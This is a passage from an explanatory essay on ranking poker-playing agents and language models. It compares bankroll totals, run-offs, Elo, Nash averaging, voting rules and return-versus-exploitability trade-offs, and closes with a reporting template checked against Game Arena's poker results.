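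The same thing could happen in Game Arena. o3's returns against its nine opponents sum to 267 bb/100, and Grok 4's sum to 244. If an eleventh entrant played exactly like GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 would overtake o3 if it won over 23 bb/100 more from GPT-5 mini than o3 does. This is plausible because Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues don't publish returns for each pairing.

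Whether a copy should count depends on what the pool represents. If 40% of the players an agent will meet are tight, a pool with two tight players out of five is accurate. If the second tight player is there because a developer entered two versions of the same program, it distorts the result.

### Total winnings or elimination

The Annual Computer Poker Competition dealt with this by declaring two winners in the same event. Under the "total bankroll" rule, the program with the highest winnings against the whole field won. Under the "bankroll instant run-off" rule, the organisers removed the program with the lowest winnings, recalculated everyone's winnings from the matches already played between the remaining programs, and repeated this until one was left.

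In 2010 the two rules produced different winners in heads-up no-limit hold'em. Tartanian4, from Carnegie Mellon University, won on total bankroll but came third in the run-off, which the University of Alberta's Hyperborean won. The winners also differed in heads-up limit hold'em, where PULPO won on total bankroll and Rockhopper won the run-off. Teams could enter a different program under each rule, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

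In the Kuhn pool with two tight players, the rules can give different results for the same programs. Agent 2 has the highest total. In a run-off, however, the two tight players go out first, which removes Agent 2's only source of profit. Agent 2 goes out next, and Agent 3 then beats Agent 1.

A run-off cannot eliminate an agent that makes money against every other entrant. That agent's total is positive at every stage, while the lowest total is negative because all the totals add up to zero. Run-offs therefore favour agents that do well against strong opponents, whereas ranking by total bankroll favours those that win the most from weak ones. But a run-off tests agents only against the other entrants, so its winner could still be highly exploitable.

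### What Elo ratings leave out

Many leaderboards use Elo ratings instead of money. If two agents have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the formula predicts that agent $i$ wins with probability

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

After a match, agent $i$'s rating changes by a constant, often 16 or 32, times $(S-\hat p_{ij})$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The change does not depend on the size of the win.

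One agent in an earlier example lost 20 bb/100 but won 61% of its 100-hand matches, which would put its Elo rating about 78 points above its opponent's. In 1,000-hand matches it won only 12%, which would put its rating about 350 points below.

Elo ratings also depend on how many copies of each agent are in the pool. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings settle where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An agent's rating can therefore rise when more copies of an opponent it beats join the tournament. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock gets a high rating if enough scissors players enter.

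Copies of an agent can also distort Elo's predictions for other pairs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

The size of wins is easy to put back. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, had 12 language models play more than 40,000 matches of computer-generated betting games. They gave each model a strength $\alpha$ and fitted

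$$\text{chip margin}=\alpha_i-\alpha_j+\text{noise}.$$

This method works much like Elo, except that a large win counts for more than a small one. Fitting the same matches using only wins and losses ordered the models somewhat differently, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two lists.

Using chip margins doesn't solve the problem of copies, and would still put Agent 2 first in the Kuhn pool with two tight players. The method works best when the stronger agent usually beats the weaker one regardless of their styles, which seems to be true of these models. In 41 of the 47 pairs that met, the higher-rated agent came out ahead, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant.

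### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that adding copies of an agent to the pool wouldn't change the ratings. They treat the table of results as a game in which two imaginary players each choose an agent and receive whatever their agent wins from the other's. The equilibrium of this game assigns each agent a probability, which becomes its weight in the pool. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probability most evenly. An agent's rating is its average result against the weighted pool. Balduzzi and colleagues base the payoffs on the odds of winning, but returns also work in a two-player zero-sum game.

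For the four Kuhn players, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Agents 1 and 2 both lose to Agent 3, so they get no weight.
2. Agent 3 and the tight player break even, so they can share the weight. The tight player can have at most a quarter, because with any more it would pay to choose Agent 2.
3. The most even split allowed is three-quarters for Agent 3 and a quarter for the tight player.
4. Agent 2's rating is ¾ × (−3) + ¼ × 9 = 0. Agent 3 and the tight player also score 0, and Agent 1 scores −3.

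If a second tight player joins, the two copies get an eighth each and every rating stays the same.

However, the ratings aren't very useful here. Three of the four players tie for first place, including the tight player, which lost the most money. The weights can also jump after a small change in the data, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. Agent 3 and the tight player break even on average, but in a real match one of them would finish slightly ahead by luck. If it were Agent 3, all the weight would move to Agent 3 and Agent 2's rating would drop from 0 to −3. If it were the tight player, Agent 2 would stay tied for first.

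Lanctot, Larson and colleagues found similar problems in real benchmarks. When they applied Nash averaging to eight agents playing 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight. After they added a human and a random player, four games again received weight, but only one of them was from the original four. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on the only task where GPT-4 didn't come first, and GPT-4 ended up tied with GPT-3.5.

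Balduzzi and colleagues point out that Nash averaging also prevents the evaluator from choosing the weights. An evaluator who knows that most of an agent's future opponents will be tight cannot include that information.

The method may be more useful for choosing opponents than for rating agents. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* used it to select a fixed set of test opponents from ten previously trained teams.

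### Voting

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues propose treating each task or match as a voter that ranks the agents, then combining the rankings with a voting rule. The rule uses only the order of the agents, so an evaluator can combine results in different units, such as chess wins and poker chips, without converting them.

One simple rule, Copeland's method, gives an agent a point for every rival it beats and half a point for every tie. If each pairing in the Kuhn table counts as one result, Agent 3 gets 2.5 points, Agent 1 gets 1.5, and Agent 2 and the tight player get 1 each. With a second tight player, Agent 3 still leads with 3 points, but Agent 2 now ties Agent 1 at 2 points, so adding a copy of a player can change the ranking. They also tested ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries, among other rules. They favour maximal lotteries, which finds the equilibrium of a game much like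 the one in Nash averaging, with vote margins as the payoffs.

Voting rules can be used for games with many players. In an analysis of about 31,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, the voting rule known as Copeland's method predicted how players would finish more accurately than Elo did, but another rule, Borda, was less accurate than Elo.

The main objection to voting is that it discards the size of wins, as Elo does. Agent 2's win of 9 antes from the tight player counts the same as Agent 3's win of 3 antes from Agent 2. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the main disadvantage of voting. Discarding size is hard to justify in poker, because every result is already in the same unit.

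### Letting a third player choose the test

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) adds a third player to the imaginary game. Two players each choose a language model, and the third chooses a prompt and earns more when it separates the two models clearly. A model's rating is how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it at equilibrium. The paper's method for selecting an equilibrium is designed so that adding copies of a model or prompt doesn't change the ratings.

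Ratings may influence how developers improve their models. In a simulation, developers who tried to maximise Elo produced models that specialised in whichever skill the prompts tested most, while those who maximised the equilibrium ratings produced models with a wider range of skills.

In poker, the third player could choose an opponent instead of a prompt. Suppose the evaluator is comparing Agents 2 and 3, and the possible opponents are the tight player and an equilibrium player. The agents' results differ by 9 antes per 36 hands against the tight player and by 3 against the equilibrium player. The third player would always choose the tight player, so Agent 2 would come first, whereas Nash averaging gave the two agents a tie.

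There is good reason not to treat game-theoretic ratings as neutral. Each method replaces the evaluator's weights with weights from a rule, which may have little to do with the opponents the agent will meet. For example, an opponent that clearly separates two agents might be rare in practice.

A noisy result can also look like a clear separation. For Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a version of this method in which the third player chooses a role. They reduce the effect of noise by replacing each difference in win rate with the probability that one model is better than the other. For poker, they average over all opponents.

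With more than two players, there can also be many equilibria, and finding one can be very hard. Marris and colleagues avoid both problems by using a looser kind of equilibrium that can be found by linear programming, and their ratings always exist and are unique. Applying such a method to six-player poker would still take a lot of data, because six agents can form 462 line-ups if the same agent can fill several seats, even ignoring seating order, and each line-up would need thousands of hands.

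### Combining return and exploitability

All these methods compute one number from results within a pool, so none of them measures exploitability. An evaluator who has measured both return and exploitability still has to decide how to combine or report them.

The table below also includes two variants from the original Kuhn example. Agent 4 plays like Agent 3 but bluffs with every jack from the second seat. Agent 5 plays like Agent 2 but checks the queen from the second seat. As before, returns are in antes per hand against a pool that is half equilibrium players and half tight players.

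| | Return | Exploitability | Better on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −0.056 | 0.333 | Agents 3 and 4 |
| Agent 2 | 0.083 | 0.500 | Agent 5 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Agent 4 | 0.056 | 0.111 | None |
| Agent 5 | 0.125 | 0.417 | None |

**A weighted difference.** The evaluator calculates return minus $\lambda$ times exploitability and picks the highest score. The weight $\lambda$ has a concrete meaning. Suppose a share $h$ of the agent's opponents know its strategy and play a best response, while the rest come from the pool. The agent's average result is then

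$$(1-h)\times\text{return}-h\times\text{exploitability},$$

which ranks agents in the same order as the weighted difference with $\lambda=h/(1-h)$. Agent 5 is the best choice if $h$ is below 19%, Agent 4 if it is between 19% and 33%, and Agent 3 if it is higher.

The rock-paper-scissors benchmark from Lanctot and colleagues sets $\lambda$ to 1. This is equivalent to assuming that half of all opponents are the worst one in the pool, which is very pessimistic for most uses. A weighted difference makes sense when someone has to choose a single agent and can defend an estimate of $h$.

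Both metrics also have to be in the same unit. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* gives return in bb/100 and exploitability in mbb/hand. Subtracting the printed numbers for its PPO agent would give 5.6 − 7.1 = −1.5, but 7.1 mbb/hand is 0.71 bb/100, so the difference is actually +4.9. Singla and colleagues average nine skill scores that can't be converted to a common unit.

The evaluator can set a limit on exploitability, rule out every agent above it, and pick the one with the highest return from the rest. With a limit of 0.2 antes per hand, the evaluator picks Agent 4, and with a limit of 0.45, Agent 5. This method suits an agent that will play for real money, because its owner may know how much they can afford to lose but not how many opponents will be experts. In hold'em, though, a search gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so an agent might pass because the search was too weak.

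**A plot of undominated agents.** The evaluator plots return against exploitability and marks the agents that no other agent beats on both. This eliminates Agents 1 and 2 without weighting the two metrics or converting them to a common unit. The plot suits research papers because readers can see what each training method gains and gives up. The drawback is that several agents usually remain.

The choice of axes can change how agents compare. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* plots win rate against exploitability, and PPO looks like a reasonable compromise there because no agent has a higher win rate. If the plot used return instead of win rate, ISO-LLM would beat PPO on both axes, although the paper's exploitability figures are unreliable.

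An evaluator can report the metrics side by side without combining them or naming an overall winner. This suits public leaderboards, whose readers have different uses in mind. It also suits any study that hasn't searched seriously for an agent's weaknesses, and most studies of language models in poker haven't.

Comparing Agents 1, 2 and 3 in pairs, and preferring whichever does better on most metrics, gives no overall winner. Agent 1 beats Agent 2 on win rate and exploitability, Agent 2 beats Agent 3 on win rate and return, and Agent 3 beats Agent 1 on return and exploitability. Every agent loses to another by two metrics to one, so ranking them requires deciding which metrics matter more.

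### A reporting template

An author who picks the main metric after seeing the results could declare any of those three agents the winner. A good report therefore names the metric in advance and includes enough detail for readers to try other metrics and weights. The table lists what to include, with Game Arena's poker results as an example.

| What to report | What Game Arena gives | What is missing |
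|---|---|---|
| Primary metric, named in advance | Return in bb/100 | A dated record that the choice came before the matches |
| Return against each opponent, with intervals | Overall return for each model, with 95% intervals | Returns for the 45 pairings |
| Pool members and weights | Ten models with equal weights | Why Claude Haiku 4.5 is on the list of selected models but not in the poker results |
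| Held-out opponents | None | Results against a player from outside the pool |
| Win rate, average win and average loss | Share of matches won in each pairing | Share of hands won, average win and average loss |
| Return by pot size, with the number of hands in each group | None | Everything |
| Exploitability, with the search method and its budget | None | Everything |
| Seats and deals | Two seats, mirrored deals, 20,000 hands per pair | Why two of the models have 64 hands fewer than the rest |
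| Seeds | Decks shuffled in advance | The seeds, and repeated runs of the same deals |
| Prompts | A description, a sample hand and public code | Results with other wordings |
| Model versions | Model names, with each provider's default settings | Dated version identifiers |
| Memory rules | Full history of each 100-hand episode, with all cards revealed | Results without memory, to show how much it matters |
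| Illegal actions | One retry, then a check or fold | How often this happened, and what happens if a model exceeds the 60-minute limit |

Game Arena is one of the best-documented studies of language models in poker, but it still has many gaps. Anyone could fill several of them from the published hands, including the returns for each pairing, the share of hands won, the average win and loss, and the returns by pot size. Readers could also use the returns by pot size to check the overall return, a check that *Implicit Strategic Optimization* fails.

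The returns for each pairing would be the most useful addition. With them, a reader who expects to meet mostly tight opponents could choose new weights and recalculate every model's return. If the pairings are independent and $s_b$ is the standard error against opponent $b$, the new return has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\sum_b w_b^2 s_b^2}.$$

Measuring exploitability and performance against held-out opponents would require new matches. A match against GTO Wizard AI would test the model against an opponent from outside the pool and give a lower bound on the model's exploitability, if the model played under the same memory rules as in Game Arena.
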